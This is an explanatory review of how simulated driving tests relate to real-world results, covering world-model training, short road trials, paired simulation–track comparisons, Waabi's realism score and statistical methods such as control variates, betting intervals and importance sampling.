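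The results in the 2025 paper concern steering, and the learned policy's control of speed is still limited. In version 0.10, the standard mode, called Chill, used the policy to steer and a conventional program to follow the car ahead. The policy controlled speed only in an optional Experimental mode. With the model for version 0.11, users of the test release came to prefer Experimental mode to the conventional speed control. Their preference suggests that the policy drives acceptably, but it is weak evidence of how often the policy would fail without them, because they choose when to turn it on and can take over at any time.

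The release notes also argue that a policy won't exploit a world model's flaws if it is the smaller of the two networks. This is a hypothesis, and one reason to doubt it is that even a small network can detect a simple flaw, such as lane lines that fade each time the model redraws them. The notes show that image quality improves with more data and a larger world model, which is encouraging but doesn't test whether the policy exploits flaws.

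### Gains from generated data

Other developers use generated data without putting the policy on a road. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) added 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator to about four million real ones to give a world model more examples of bad driving. Some of the CARLA clips showed a car with randomly chosen steering and speed. The added clips reduced the average difference between the requested and generated paths from 1.18 to 0.86 on real drives from a dataset the model hadn't trained on.

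ReSim's driving gains were measured on recorded data. A planner that generates a video of the next four seconds and then reads a path from it scored 86.6 on NAVSIM, against 84.6 for the best earlier planner based on a world model. ReSim can also choose between the plans of two policies by generating a video of each and estimating which is safer. On 300 scenes in which exactly one policy failed, this raised the score from about 47 for either policy alone to 74.1. Averaging the two plans scored 66.8, so choosing between them added only 7.3 points over averaging. The paper leaves open how to train a policy inside ReSim's generated world.

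Liu and colleagues tested OpenLongTail, which turns dashcam clips into multi-camera recordings, by training an Alpamayo policy further and running it through rare events in another simulator, AlpaSim. The policy's score rose from 0.534 to 0.748, but most of that gain came from training on 10,000 randomly chosen ordinary drives, which brought the score to 0.716. The generated views added the remaining 0.032, while real multi-camera recordings of rare events would have added 0.048.

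The collision rate also fell from 11.1% to zero with the generated views. Liu and colleagues describe a test of 53 events, but their percentages are consistent with a total of about 18. If there were about 18 events, the improvement is a difference of two collisions.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) trains a policy in a generated world by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and receives a reward for good outcomes. After this training, the policy brakes earlier for a merging car that the baseline hits, but this comparison is also simulated.

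### Road trials in 2026

The most informative road trial of this kind followed training in reconstructed streets. *RAD*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, had already used large-scale reinforcement learning to train an end-to-end policy in Gaussian reconstructions. In *World Engine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to Huawei's driving system, which is in more than a million vehicles.

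They first trained a base policy on more than 80,000 hours of driving, then looked for recorded situations in which its plans would have led to a crash or off the road. They rebuilt these scenes with Gaussian splatting, and a separate model varied how the other road users behaved. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy π to maximize

E[ R − λ Σ_t KL(π(·|o_t) ‖ π_ref(·|o_t)) ].

R is the total reward for safety, comfort and progress. The KL term measures how much the policy's choices, given the camera images o_t, differ from those of the base policy π_ref, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. This should keep the policy's normal driving from getting worse while it trains on emergencies.

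In Huawei's simulated tests, collisions fell by 45.5% with cars cutting in, 15.8% with pedestrians and cyclists in rare situations, and 13.2% with moving objects in ordinary driving. Five of every six training clips in this stage came from ordinary driving, but a smaller experiment on public data suggests that they did not cause the improvement. In that experiment, further training on ordinary drives alone slightly lowered the closed-loop score in rare scenes, from 61.0 to 60.2.

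The road trial took place in Shanghai with an AITO M9, a production car. It consisted of two daytime runs on a 65 km route and one night run on a 70 km route, about 200 km altogether. The retrained policy needed no interventions, while the base policy needed one, after it failed to respond to a car cutting in.

*World Engine* concludes from this that the safety gains transfer to production vehicles. The trial shows that the retrained policy can drive these roads, but it is far too short to show that the policy is safer. If the two policies were equally safe, there would still be a 50% chance that the single intervention happened under the base policy. Even 200 km without an intervention is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of one every 67 km. If the base policy needed an intervention every 200 km and retraining halved that rate, a tester would have to drive roughly 9,000 km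 with each policy to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The two policies also met different traffic, which could explain the difference in interventions.

*DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning without human demonstrations and then run on a small fleet in real traffic. The policy receives a list of road users, a local map and goal points. Like the policy in Müller's truck, it does not receive camera images. Its training included errors recorded from the car's perception software. The road evidence is a demonstration on a crowded urban street, which shows that the policy can drive there but not how often it fails.

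There is less evidence for generated worlds. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving*, also from 2026, trained a policy for 100,000 three-second episodes in a learned world model and then refined it in CARLA. The physical vehicle in that study was a small automated guided vehicle, so the study doesn't show whether the results carry over to a full-sized car.

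### Why a test in the training simulator hides cheating

A simulated score combines how well a policy would drive on the road with any advantage it gets from the simulator's flaws:

simulated score = road score + advantage from flaws.

Training raises a policy's total score in simulation, whether the gain comes from better driving or from flaws in the simulator. Suppose policy A would score 0.80 on the road and gains 0.02 from flaws, while policy B would score 0.70 and gains 0.15. Training would select B, which scores 0.85 in the simulator against A's 0.82, even though A is better on the road. A test in the same simulator wouldn't reveal the error, because B has the same advantage there.

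Testing on new streets doesn't solve this if the flaw comes from the renderer, because poles on an unfamiliar street have the same smears beside them. *ParkingWorld* (2026) trains, corrects and evaluates a parking policy in a single Gaussian simulator, so its evaluation can't rule out that the policy relies on such flaws. The public part of *World Engine* has the same limitation, since its test scenes are new but rendered with the same method as the training scenes.

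A policy can also exploit the scoring rules. In *World Engine*'s public tests, a run is a success if the car avoids a crash and stays on the road for four seconds. One version of training raised the success rate from 73.7% to 87.2% but lowered the progress score from 46.7 to 32.5, so the policy may partly have learned to avoid trouble by driving slowly. The full method's improvement is more convincing because it reached an 88.9% success rate with a progress score of 47.7.

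Running the policy in an independent simulator can reveal that it exploits a flaw in the first one, provided that the second doesn't share the flaw. A more direct check would be to mount a second camera half a metre to the side on a real car, then compare the policy's steering from that camera's images with its steering from simulated images of the same view. If the policy corrects its course only when given the simulated images, it is probably relying on an artefact. The tester could also take a real image from the centre of the lane and add a smear beside a pole. If the policy then starts to turn, it is reacting to the smear.

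### When the policy transfers but the result does not

A simulator that can train a good policy may still be a poor place to test one. Bewley and colleagues used a cartoon-like simulator to train a policy that could drive a real lane, but the same simulator gave misleading test scores. On simulated images, the policy with no adaptation had a lower balanced error than driving straight (0.055 against 0.087). On the road, it went only 9 metres between interventions, compared with 23 for driving straight.

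Some training methods deliberately make the simulator less realistic, which makes it less suitable for testing. Domain randomization, for example, may include fog, odd colours and faulty steering far more often than they occur in reality. This can make a policy more robust, but its crash rate across those variations is not an estimate of its crash rate in any real city.

Conversely, an accurate replica of one street might correctly predict which policies will fail there, but a policy trained only on that replica could be useless on another street. If a simulator correctly predicts that a badly trained policy will crash, the test result transfers even though the policy is unfit for the road.

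A successful road trial therefore can't validate earlier simulated figures. Even if Huawei's retrained policy drove another 10,000 km without an intervention, that alone wouldn't show that the 45.5% reduction in simulated collisions was accurate. To check the figure, a tester would have to run the original and retrained policies through matching cut-ins in simulation and on a test track, then compare the reduction in collisions in each setting.

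## Comparing simulated outcomes with real ones

The most direct way to check a simulated result is a paired test, which runs the same situation in simulation and with a real vehicle and compares the outcomes. This tests the whole simulator at once, including the images and the model of the car.

### Four possible results

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran paired tests in simulation and on a track, using a full-size car and Apollo, an open-source driving system. On the track, at a test site in California, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road and hesitated partway. The researchers had already tried 1,294 combinations of when the pedestrian set off, how far it walked and how long it hesitated in a simulated copy of the junction. They repeated seven of these cases on the track, two that had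 failed in simulation and five that had passed, for a total of 23 runs. A run failed if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre.

| | Failed on the track | Passed on the track |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failed in simulation | 5 (failures caught) | 3 (false alarms) |
| Passed in simulation | 1 (failure missed) | 14 (passes confirmed) |

Two shares summarize the table:

share of real failures caught = 5 / (5 + 1) = 83%

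share of simulated failures that are real = 5 / (5 + 3) = 62.5%

If the first share is low, simulation creates false confidence, and if the second is low, it creates false alarms. Testers need both shares, because a simulator that predicted failure in every run would catch every real failure but raise many false alarms. Overall agreement, 83% here (19 of 23 runs), is less useful because a simulator that predicted a pass in every run would match the track results 74% of the time without catching any failures.

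The share of failures caught also depends on how the testers chose the cases. Only about 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs failed, but the two failing cases supplied 8 of the 23 track runs. If the rates from the track held for all 1,294 combinations, about 16 of the 26 simulated failures would be real, and about 85 of the 1,268 simulated passes would fail on the track, since 1 in 15 track runs of passing cases ended in failure. The simulator would then have caught only 16% of the real failures. That figure is very rough, because it rests on a single missed failure and because 10 of the 15 runs came from cases chosen to be close to simulated failures. A better estimate would need a random sample of the simulated passes, repeated on the track.

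Verdicts also don't show how close a run came to the limit. One of the five caught failures broke the 2.5-metre limit by only 6 centimetres. The error was much larger in the missed failure, where the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track.

Two failures of the same test can have different causes. In one run, Apollo didn't detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. In another, Apollo kept switching between yielding and going first. Fixing these faults would mean changing different parts of the software, so a paired test should record the cause of each failure as well as the pass/fail result.

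### Replacing simulated parts with real ones

When the verdicts disagree, the table doesn't show which part of the simulator is responsible. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small-scale car with its simulated copy, but studies of this kind mostly documented the gap without isolating its causes. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for the causes by running a model car in four set-ups:

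- software only: the simulator supplies the sensor data and moves the car
- vehicle-in-the-loop: a real car carries out the commands, but the driving system receives simulated sensor data
- mixed reality: the real car uses its own camera and lidar, with simulated objects inserted into the data
- real: the car, sensors and obstacles are all real

Motion-capture cameras tracked the real car 100 times a second, so that the simulated view could follow its movements.

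The researchers tested two driving systems. One was Dave-2, an end-to-end network that drives from camera images and was trained on real footage from one of the test rooms. The other was a modular system that found obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them. Each system drove an easy course with obstacles on straight sections, a hard course with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and a different track in an unfamiliar room. The table shows how many runs ended with the car crashing or leaving the track.

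| System and course | Real | Software only | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

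The software-only test missed the real failures in both rows that had any, and the only failures it produced were false alarms. A developer relying on it would have tried to fix the end-to-end system on a course it could already drive, and then used the system in a room where it failed every time.

Mixed reality matched the real number of failures in every row. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%, so the equal counts on the hard course are weak evidence by themselves. The failure locations make the match more convincing, because the modular system hit the same obstacle in mixed reality as in the real runs, though it left the track at slightly different points.

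### The perception gap and the actuation gap

The perception gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor data. The actuation gap is the difference in how the simulated and real vehicles respond to the same commands. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removes most of the actuation gap, because a real car carries out the commands, but leaves the perception gap.

On the hard course, the end-to-end system still failed all five runs when a real car carried out its commands. It passed all five when it also received mixed-reality images, which are real camera images with simulated obstacles added. The fully simulated images therefore probably caused the false alarms. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the fully simulated images scored only 0.21 against real images with obstacles, while the mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The higher score is unsurprising, since most of each mixed-reality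 image came from the car's own camera.

For the modular system, the researchers bypassed the lidar and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then passed all eight runs, in software and with the real car, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The real failures had come from lidar perception, and the simulated lidar data was too clean to reproduce them.

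The actuation gap was also large. When the researchers replayed the same commands in simulation, the simulated car's turning radius was 45% too small on left turns and 14% too small on right turns. They suspect the simulator's developers calibrated it mainly on right turns. Braking distance was 12% too short on average, though the difference varied a lot between runs. These errors may have mattered less in the driving tests because the driving systems could keep correcting the car's course.

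The researchers conclude that the perception gap affected driving more than the actuation gap did. This is well supported for the model car but may not hold for a full-size vehicle. The model car drove at walking pace or slower and could stop in 18 centimetres, so braking errors had little chance to cause a crash. The tracks were simple, and the researchers acknowledge that their renderer was not fully photorealistic, which may have enlarged the perception gap. With better images and a heavier vehicle, the actuation gap could determine more of the test outcomes.

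A weakness of mixed reality is that the simulated part of the image is often the hazard itself. In the model-car study, the outline of a simulated obstacle 40 centimetres away overlapped that of the real obstacle by 81%. With two obstacles side by side at 160 centimetres, the overlap was only 29%.

Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes how the company drives a full-size truck on a track while modifying its live camera and lidar data, so that the onboard software responds to simulated road users and traffic lights. Developers can therefore test emergencies without endangering anyone. But if the truck fails to brake for a simulated pedestrian, the cause may still be the rendering. Developers could check by repeating some of the runs with a physical dummy in the same place.

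### Cam2Sim: changing only the images

Better images can also be tested without a real car in the loop. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) used CARLA to rebuild a 450-metre residential street in Munich, including its bends and parked cars. They ran a version of Dave-2 in a real Volkswagen on the street, in CARLA with its ordinary images, and in CARLA with images from a Gaussian-splat reconstruction. The network steered while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h.

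| Three runs in each setting | Real street | CARLA with Gaussian splats | Ordinary CARLA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Largest gap from the real path | – | 2.22 m | – |
| Average steering jitter (rad/s) | 1.17 | 0.87 | – |

CARLA simulated the car's motion in both versions, so the different results probably came from the images. Along the recorded path, the splats reduced the FID, a measure of how much simulated images differ from real ones, from 246 to 38.

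Using splats removed a false alarm, but the experiment can't show whether a simulator with splats would reproduce a real failure, because the real car never failed. A simulator that reported a pass on every run would have matched the real results equally well. Three passes in three runs are also consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

The simulated and real paths matched less closely than the verdicts did. With the splats, the car was outside a corridor that the real runs never left for 67% of the route, and while outside it averaged about half a metre beyond the edge. It also steered more smoothly than the real car. These differences didn't cause a crash on this street, but half a metre could matter beside an opening car door.

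Jannussi and colleagues could also test an earlier version of the network that does fail on the real street. If it failed at the same bend with the splats, that would be much stronger evidence that the simulator can find faults.

### What photorealism leaves untouched

In Cam2Sim, the car drove at a fixed speed past parked cars, so the tests didn't cover braking or the reactions of other drivers. Even perfect images would not correct errors in how the simulator models these.

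When Fremont and colleagues fed the pedestrian timings recorded on the track back into their simulator, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't correctly model the effect of driving slightly uphill. Such an error could make a policy take a different path through a junction in simulation than on the road, even if the simulated image of the junction were perfect.

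Computing delay is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the images. At 30 metres per second, an extra tenth of a second before braking adds 3 metres to a truck's stopping distance. In the model-car study, the driving software ran on the same workstation in all four set-ups to keep the delays comparable. This made it easier to isolate the other causes, but prevented the study from measuring the effect of moving the software to a car's own computer.

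Other drivers are hard to include in a paired test. On a track, the tester can make a dummy follow the same path as in simulation, but this doesn't show how real people would respond. *DriveE2E* replays recorded traffic, partly because existing models of reactive drivers can behave erratically at busy junctions, but recorded traffic can't react to the ego vehicle. A paired test in traffic should therefore record what the other drivers did, so that the tester can separate their reactions from errors in the images or the car model.

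### Runs that differ on repetition

A real vehicle can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. In one of Fremont and colleagues' test cases, the vehicle failed once and passed twice on the track. In another, its closest distance to the pedestrian dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Some of this variation probably came from the equipment, because an operator had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

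When Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs five times each with identical settings, the simulated paths also varied. Their simulator was deterministic, so the variation had to come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. On a measure that combines distance and timing, the average difference was 0.17–0.37 between simulated paths and 0.90–1.39 between simulated and real paths, so random variation alone can't explain the gap between simulation and reality.

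The simulator can also introduce variation. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of CARLA driving scenarios were potentially flaky, meaning that the same test could give different results. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it actually places in the scene, so two runs with the same settings may have different traffic without the tester knowing. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists further causes in a study of a mobile robot: the physics engine, the order of events, communication delays and changes in the neural network's running time.

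This variation makes single pairs of runs misleading. If a car fails a test with probability p, two independent runs give the same verdict with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

When one simulated run is compared with one track run, even a perfect simulator would agree with the track only 50% of the time for a car that fails half the time, and 82% of the time for a car that fails 10% of the time.

A tester should repeat each case in simulation and in reality, then compare the failure rates. Comparing real runs with one another shows how closely simulated and real results can agree. But real runs take a lot of labor. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up their test, and another half day for some 25 runs. Simulated repeats take less labor, but they can't correct a systematic error. If the simulated lidar never misses an obstacle that the real lidar often misses,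 more simulated runs will make the estimated failure rate more precise, but it will still be wrong.

### How rarely researchers compare verdicts

Few published studies report paired verdicts from simulation and the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies and found that 179 (76%) tried to reduce the sim-to-real gap and 132 made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality, though such a comparison may cover only images or lidar points. Only 34 studies reported any safety outcome, such as collisions or time to collision, and 8 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates.

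The mapping sorts most of the measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used measurements from more than one family, and three used all four. A study that measures only image quality can't show whether a flaw changes the driving or the test verdict. Even the 61 studies may not have traced a flaw through to a verdict, and the mapping didn't count how many did.

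Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that including real-world content in a simulator doesn't establish that simulated and physical verdicts agree. For example, the vehicle-in-the-loop tests of the end-to-end system used a real car on a real floor, yet produced five false alarms in five runs on the hard course. The mapping calls for shared collections of paired runs that report all four cells of the pass/fail table and separate routine cases from those close to the pass mark.

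The mapping covers only peer-reviewed work since 2018, so it leaves out most of what companies know about their own simulators. Developers with large fleets can collect far more paired data than universities can, but they seldom publish it.

### Waabi's 99.7% realism score

Waabi is an exception, at least in publishing a number. In March 2025, its founder, Raquel Urtasun, announced that its simulator, Waabi World, had achieved a realism score of 99.7% in paired tests. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes the procedure. Waabi recreates a real drive in the simulator, lets the same release of its software drive from the same starting point, and compares the simulated path with the real one. The formula is

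realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

Pairing simulated runs with real ones avoids misleading averages. Urtasun points out that a truck might brake hard for imaginary pedestrians in simulation and equally often for pieces of tyre on the road, so the averages would match even though the causes differ.

The formula doesn't specify what the distance is relative to. It seems to be the distance travelled, because Urtasun says in TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* that Waabi can predict positions to within 10 centimetres when a truck advances 30 metres. The company tests snippets of about 20 seconds, in which a truck moving at 30 metres per second covers 600 metres. An error of 0.3% of that distance is 1.8 metres, about half the width of a lane.

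If the score does divide by the distance covered in the whole snippet, it can stay high despite serious errors. If the real truck changes lanes and the simulated one doesn't, they end up about 3.7 metres apart. That is 0.6% of 600 metres, so the score is still at least 99.4%. If the real truck stops a metre short of a stationary car after 300 metres, and the simulated truck travels 2 metres further and hits it, the score is above 99% even though the simulation shows a collision that didn't happen.

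Waabi's five published examples show lane changes, merging traffic and an exit ramp, with scores between 99.0% and 99.8%. They are evidence that the simulator reproduces ordinary motorway driving well. The full tests also include hard braking, but in its announcement Waabi doesn't break down the results by type of event or say how many real failures the simulator missed. In the syndicated article in TTNews, Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at Waabi's competitor Wayve, called 99.7% a strong result but said its significance was unclear without technical details.

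On its website, Waabi also gives the simulator's average score as 99.7%. The company could make this figure much more informative by filling in the verdict table from its existing pairs. It would need to count the snippets in which the real truck braked hard or came too close to another vehicle, then report how many of those events also happened in simulation and how many such events happened only in simulation.

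## Combining simulated and real tests in one estimate

A developer usually has too few real drives to estimate precisely how often a car comes too close to others. A simulator can supply thousands more drives, but the rate in simulation may differ from the rate on the road.

Tests of video world models show why that is risky. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) had eleven models generate 16 continuations of each of 200 recorded drives, then compared quantities such as the gap to the car ahead with their real values. If a model produced every outcome as often as it occurs in reality, the real value would be equally likely to hold any rank among the 17 values, so it would fall outside the generated range in 2 of 17 cases, or 11.8%. It did so in 28–61% of cases, depending on the model. In one drive, chosen to show the problem, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of the continuations,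 so a policy that brakes too late would have looked safe in all of them.

A simulator that produces the wrong rates can still make an estimate more precise if some of its runs are matched with real tests. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with control variates, a standard statistical technique that uses a measurement that is easy to collect to correct the average of one that is harder to collect.

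### How the correction works

Suppose a developer drives 200 real scenes and finds that the car's closest distance to another vehicle averages 10.0 metres. The average is 12.0 metres in simulated copies of those scenes and 12.6 metres in 10,000 more simulated scenes. The simulated distances may be 2 metres too long, but that error affects both simulated averages equally. The 0.6-metre difference between them suggests that the closest distances in the 200 real scenes happened to be shorter than usual, so the developer's estimate of the real average should be a little higher than 10.0 metres.

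Let F be the real result of a scene and G the simulated one. With n paired scenes and k scenes that exist only in simulation, the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − β·Gᵢ) + (1/k) Σ β·G′ⱼ.

The number β sets how much of the difference between the simulated averages to pass on. If β is 0.8, the estimate is 10.0 + 0.8 × (12.6 − 12.0) = 10.48 metres. The best value is

β = k/(k + n) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G),

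which is zero if the simulated and real results are unrelated.

Simulator bias cancels because the formula subtracts one simulated average and adds another. If every simulated distance were 5 metres longer, both averages would rise by 5 and the estimate would stay at 10.48. Errors that vary from test to test also cancel on average. The estimate is only "essentially" unbiased because developers usually calculate β from the same pairs they use for the estimate. This adds a bias that shrinks as 1/n, faster than the random error, which shrinks as 1/√n. Calculating β from separate data removes this bias.

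The cancellation works only if the paired and simulation-only scenes come from the same conditions. If the 10,000 extra scenes contained more heavy traffic and averaged 11.4 metres, the formula would lower the estimate to 9.52 metres, even though the car drives no differently. More simulations would make this wrong correction more precise without fixing it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real data collection often favours "interesting" or safety-critical scenes, which violates this requirement. A developer with a generative simulator can't add a thousand snowstorms to the simulation-only set unless snow is just as common in the paired set.

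Both sets also need the same simulator and driving policy. If the developer rebuilt the paired scenes in 3D but generated the others with a video model, the two averages would have different biases, and the difference between those biases would go into the estimate.

### What a correlation is worth

With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂) = Var(F)/n × (1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. Real tests alone give Var(F)/n, so the bracket shows the benefit of simulation. For 200 pairs, 10,000 extra simulations and a correlation of 0.7, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.49 = 0.52. The width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, so the interval shrinks to 0.72 of its original width. The developer would need 200/0.52, or about 385, real tests to get the same result without simulation.

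| Correlation | Interval narrower by | Equivalent number of real tests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 4.5% | 219 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 265 |
| 0.7 | 28% | 385 |
| 0.9 | 55% | 971 |

Simulation can't reduce the variance below 1 − ρ² of its original value, however many runs the developer adds. At a correlation of 0.7, unlimited simulation would make the combined estimate as precise as one from 392 real tests, only seven more than with the 10,000 runs. Improving the simulator to raise that correlation would help far more than adding runs.

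The correlation has little to do with whether the simulated average is right. A simulator whose results are always exactly 2 metres too high has a correlation of 1 with reality. If a simulator gets the average right but mixes up which scenes are tight, the correlation may be near 0, and the method then gains almost nothing from the simulated tests.

### Savings in three experiments

Luo and colleagues' first experiment used only simulated data, with scenes from nuPlan, a public dataset for testing planners. They used a simulation in which other road users kept to fixed paths to predict the results of one that took more computation, in which road users reacted. For one measure in scenes near a long vehicle, the two simulations' results had a correlation of 0.79. About 350 pairs of tests, one from each simulation, plus 1,669 extra fixed-path tests gave an interval of the same width as 715 reactive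 tests alone.

The second experiment compared real drives with an internal reconstruction-based simulator. For each event, the simulator replayed two seconds of the recording, then the policy drove for eight seconds. This gave 138 pairs of real and simulated drives at junctions and 75 on curves. The researchers measured the distance to the nearest vehicle and the car's average distance from the lane centre, and the correlations between real and simulated results all exceeded 0.9. Adding simulation reduced the variance of the estimates by 70–83%. The best case was the distance to the nearest vehicle at junctions, where 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations gave an estimate as precise as 807 real tests would.

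That is a large saving, but both measures describe ordinary driving. Distance to other vehicles also varies a lot between scenes for reasons unrelated to the policy. A junction that is empty on the road is also empty in the simulation, so the correlation can be high even if the simulated car never repeats the real car's mistakes. The experiment doesn't show that the same simulator would predict collisions nearly as well.

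The third experiment measured how accurately a four-legged robot followed a commanded velocity for two seconds. The correlation between simulation and reality was only 0.07, and with 200 pairs and 400 extra simulations the variance fell by 0.3%.

To improve a weak correlation, Luo and colleagues train a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and other facts about the scene. They then use the network's predictions in place of G. For the robot, they added the commanded velocity as an input, and the correlation rose to 0.62. Much of that improvement may come from the velocity command itself, since the simulated result alone was such a weak predictor.

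The network needs training data, and any pairs it uses are no longer available for the estimate. If m pairs remain and the new correlation is r, training pays off only if

(1 − k/(k + m) × r²)/m < (1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²)/n.

*Sim2Val* gives a simpler condition that ignores the pairs lost to training, so any increase in correlation would satisfy it. For the robot, 50 of the 200 pairs were used for training, so the new correlation had to exceed about 0.59 for training to reduce the variance. It was 0.62, which was barely enough. The paper says that matching the result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but this figure also ignores the pairs used for training. The variance actually fell by about 6%, equivalent to running about 6% more tests.

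A network trained only on other kinds of scenes uses up none of the pairs, and in nuPlan such a network still improved the correlation.

### When pairs or tests are scarce

Simulating an exact copy of every real test isn't always possible. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network on related results, such as those from drives in another country or from earlier versions of the driving policy. It averages the network's predictions over scenes from the target conditions, then corrects that average using the network's errors on real tests it wasn't trained on. Using US results reduced the variance of an estimate for Germany by 15–20%. Using results from five earlier policies reduced the variance of an estimate for a new version by 38.4%, though that experiment used closed-loop simulation instead of real driving. The related results needn't come from the conditions in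 which the car will drive, but the scenes used in the final estimate must represent those conditions.

With small samples, a 95% interval may also contain the true value less than 95% of the time. *Sim2Val* calculates its interval from an estimated variance, which can be too low. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, checked intervals against a known answer and found that intervals of this type could become less reliable as they added simulations. Their method, SureSim, fixes β at 1 and uses limits that are valid for any number of tests. In tests of a robot arm, it reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25% with 60 pairs and a correlation of 0.59–0.72, but it saved no trials when the correlation was about zero.

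### Why rare failures are harder

The savings mostly disappear for rare failures. Suppose 1 real run in 1,000 fails. The simulation also fails in 80% of those cases, but it wrongly fails in 1% of the safe ones. That may sound like a good simulator. In 100,000 runs, however, it would reproduce 80 of the 100 real failures and add 999 false alarms. With F and G equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the correlation is

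ρ = (0.0008 − 0.001 × 0.01079)/√(0.000999 × 0.01067) ≈ 0.24.

Since ρ² is about 0.06, even unlimited simulation reduces the variance by only 6%. To estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 20%, a developer would need about 25,000 real runs without the simulator and 23,500 with it.

False alarms limit the saving more than missed failures do. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of safe runs would increase the saving from 6% to 36%. Reproducing every real failure, with the false alarms unchanged, would increase it from 6% to only 9%.

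A developer with 200 real tests faces a worse problem, because there is an 82% chance that none of them fails. If none fails, the calculated covariance and β are both zero. The formula then gives a failure rate of zero with an estimated variance of zero, which makes the result look certain.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid this false precision. For each possible failure rate m, their program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against m before every real test:

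new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(y − m)).

Here y is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the stake. If m is the true rate, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance of the money ever growing to 20 units is at most 5%. The program can therefore rule out any value of m for which the money reaches 20 units. Simulations influence only the stakes, so a bad simulator widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it. Across synthetic data and real robot tests, the intervals were on average about half as wide as those from other methods.

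If every real run passes, even the largest permitted stake multiplies the money by at most 1/(1 − m) per run. To rule out a failure rate of m, the developer therefore needs enough runs, n, for (1 − m)ⁿ to fall to 0.05, the same equation that gave 275 million miles for road deaths. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 real runs without a failure, however good the simulator is.

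Luo and colleagues limit their method to average performance. They stress that measuring tail risks (rare but severe outcomes) and testing known types of failure are also critical and need other methods.

### Using the simulator to choose real tests

The simulator in the rare-failure example is much more useful for deciding which real tests to run. A developer can test dangerous scenes more often than they occur, then give each failure less weight to compensate. This is called importance sampling. If p(x) is how often scene x occurs on the road and q(x) is how often the developer tests it, the estimate from M real tests is

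failure rate ≈ (1/M) Σ 1{run i fails} × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

That simulator predicts failure in 1.079% of scenes. Suppose the developer devotes one real test in six to those scenes. A failure there gets a weight of 0.01079/(1/6), or 0.065, and a failure in any other scene gets 0.98921/(5/6), or 1.19. The variance falls by 71%, as if the developer had run 3.5 times as many real tests. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from failures that the simulator misses, and false alarms now add little.

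The saving depends on being able to stage the chosen scenes. For a pedestrian running into the road, that means using a test track and a dummy. The developer also has to know how common the scenes are. If a type of failure never appears in simulation, a developer who tests too few scenes beyond the chosen ones will probably miss it.

One safeguard is to model how wrong the cheap prediction could be. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, do this in a general engineering method that isn't specific to driving. From a few expensive tests, a statistical model predicts the severity of each possible case, with a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). If a severity above t counts as failure, the predicted chance of failure is

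π(x) = 1 − Φ((t − μ(x))/σ(x)),

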